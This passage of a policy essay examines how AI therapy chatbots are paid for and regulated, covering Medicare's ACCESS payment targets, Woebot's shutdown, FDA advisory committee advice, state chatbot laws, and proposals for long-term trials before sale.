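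Medicare is also trying payment for measured improvement. Its ACCESS programme began in July 2026 and will run for ten years, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’*. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the terms in *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*. A company treating depression or anxiety can earn up to $180 per patient in the first year, $144 from Medicare and $36 from the patient. Medicare pays $12 a month until it has paid $72, and the other $72 depends on the company's results.

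If Ruth were a patient, her PHQ-9 score would have to fall by at least 5 points, from 16 to 11 or lower. Her anxiety score would also have to meet a target. The company keeps the full payment if at least half of its patients meet all their targets.

Several of these rules suit a product built around slow recovery. Patients who disappear count as failures, so the company has a reason to find out how they are. It must keep in touch with patients, but occasional check-ins are enough, and nightly conversations earn nothing extra. A patient who starts the following year with a score under 10 meets the depression target by ending it under 10, and the company can earn up to $90 for that year, so it also has a financial reason to help people stay well.

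Other rules are weaker. With a score of 11, Ruth would still have moderate depression, and her score would have fallen by 5 points, less than the 6 that England's therapy services require for reliable change. The company can also submit her final scores about six months into the year, and her result still counts as a success if she gets worse afterwards.

A company could therefore test people repeatedly and submit the best score. Suppose someone's depression never changes and the typical error in one score is 2 points. A single final check would show a fall of 5 points about 4% of the time. If the company checked every month for eight months and chose the lowest score, that would rise to about 18%. Companies must also report scores every quarter, which gives auditors a way to catch this.

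Another rule could discourage referrals. Medicare can reduce a company's payment if too many of its patients get certain services elsewhere, including a psychiatric diagnostic evaluation, which is often the first step in therapy. The rule is meant to stop Medicare paying twice for the same care. But if Ruth hasn't improved after six weeks, sending her to an outside clinician is the right decision, and the company shouldn't lose money for it.

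CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* says that a small share of people who try to enrol may be randomly assigned to a control group. Comparing them with enrolled patients may eventually show how much of the improvement Medicare sees would have happened anyway.

Bradley Karlin of the US health research agency ARPA-H told an FDA meeting in November 2025 that private insurers look for measurable results, lasting engagement and lower costs, and that they did not yet cover standalone conversational tools. He also warned that generative AI could increase engagement without any clinical value. An insurer that insists on lasting engagement would have rejected Mindsurf, even though Mindsurf's benefits lasted.

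### Why Woebot closed

Woebot's maker retired its therapy chatbot on June 30, 2025, eight years after launching it (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). She also argued that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025).

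In 2021 the FDA gave a Woebot treatment for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up review but doesn't allow a company to sell the product as a treatment. Four years later Woebot had no authorized product.

Darcy's explanation is plausible, but founders have a reason to blame regulators when a company fails. By 2025 anyone could also talk to ChatGPT for free, which must have made a scripted chatbot harder to sell. In any case, a company that seeks authorization has to pay for trials before it can earn anything from them, while one that calls its product a wellness app can start selling immediately.

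### What the FDA asks about time

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. This puts companies at a disadvantage if they say openly that their chatbot treats depression. A company that promises to treat depression over several months and track PHQ-9 scores is more likely to face a review than one that offers to be there whenever a user feels low, which may avoid review altogether, although the user might have the same conversations with either chatbot.

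Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, defended the wellness category at the November 2025 meeting. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), he said Ash repeatedly tells people it can't diagnose them and must be paired with professional care. But in his team's study of Ash, more than a third of users had neither therapy nor psychiatric medication. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research centre, objected that the line between wellness and treatment is flawed because someone with mild problems can quickly end up in a crisis.

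The FDA had asked its advisers to consider an imaginary product, a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Their advice covered all three parts of the slow-recovery proposal:

- On expectations, they suggested automated reminders that the device is meant for a specific length of time and a specific condition.
- On measurement, they wanted a tougher comparison than a waitlist, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as how well people function in daily life.
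- On engagement, they discussed monitoring and limiting screen time, and warning people about overuse.

For a product sold without a prescription, the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the committee's advice that independent researchers should run trials "over a substantial duration of time". The committee didn't say how many months a trial should last, and its advice doesn't bind the FDA.

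In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general. It contains 26 questions and is not even draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. One idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November.

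The FDA is already trying the idea on a small scale. Its pilot, described in *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, can let companies supply unauthorized devices to ACCESS patients while collecting data for a later application. The devices must support clinician-supervised treatment. One of the first four participants is Limbic, whose product Unpacked delivers CBT in scheduled twenty-minute phone calls with an AI voice. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) reports that Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders or dementia.

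Limbic's main published evidence for this kind of AI comes from single sessions with 227 volunteers. Clinicians rated Limbic's AI above human therapists without knowing which had led each session. The result is impressive, but the ratings measure how well a session was conducted, not whether anyone was less depressed months later.

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on digital mental health products in February 2025. The guidance focuses on whether a product has a medical purpose and what its software does. These two factors determine whether it counts as a medical device and how strictly the rules apply. The guidance doesn't specify how long a benefit should last.

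### State laws and advertising rules

Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025 and Rhode Island followed in June 2026, according to Steptoe. Other states regulate how chatbots behave. New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Utah's May 2025 law on mental health chatbots restricts advertising based on what people tell the chatbots.

| Rule | What it does | What it touches |
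|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Rhode Island | Stop companies offering AI as a therapist | Expectations |
| New York | Requires reminders, at least every three hours of continued use, that the companion isn't human | Expectations, and engagement slightly |
| California | Requires break reminders at least every three hours for users known to be minors | Engagement |
| Utah | Bars companies from using what people say to target adverts at them | Engagement, by limiting one way to profit from it |
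| Federal ban on deceptive advertising | Requires evidence for health claims | Expectations, and measurement indirectly |

The reminders are too infrequent to affect most users. Ruth could talk to a companion for an hour every night for a year without reaching three hours in one sitting. None of these laws requires a company to find out whether its users recover.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal advertising rule and generally expects health claims to rest on randomized trials. A company that promised Ruth recovery in two weeks would need evidence it almost certainly doesn't have. But "recovery can take months" is true, so the rule wouldn't stop a company from using it to sell annual subscriptions. The FTC has also ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement.

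### Should companies have to prove lasting benefit before sale?

The best argument for requiring long follow-up is that short trials can't detect relapse or slowly growing dependence. Only one of the 29 trials in Gong and colleagues' review followed people for six months. Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to look for problems. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the FDA's advisers that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He added that companies may use an authorization to protect themselves when people are harmed.

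Delaying an app's release can also harm people. In the Mindsurf trial, access lowered the share of scores suggesting at least moderate depression by 12 percentage points. If a similar app would have reached 100,000 people, a one-year delay would leave roughly 12,000 more of them scoring at that level at any given time during the year. Many would turn to general assistants that no regulator has reviewed for this use. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter to the agency from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns that badly designed rules could delay access and discourage investment.

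AI companies regularly retire old models, so a chatbot may also be running on a different model by the time its twelve-month trial results arrive. Limbic's study partly addresses this problem, because its sessions were of similar quality with four different underlying models. A company would still have to show that patients do as well after the model changes.

A reasonable compromise would depend on the risk. For a chatbot that treats mild or moderate depression under a clinician's supervision, the FDA could require a three-month trial against an active comparison before sale, and allow the company to submit results from the same two groups at six and twelve months after sale begins. A company that failed to submit the later results would lose its authorization. For a chatbot that treats severe depression without a clinician's supervision, the FDA should require the six- and twelve-month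 results before sale.

The company would have to recruit both groups before sales began and track what else they used. Otherwise people in the comparison group could download the app, and the twelve-month results would show little difference between the groups even if the app worked.
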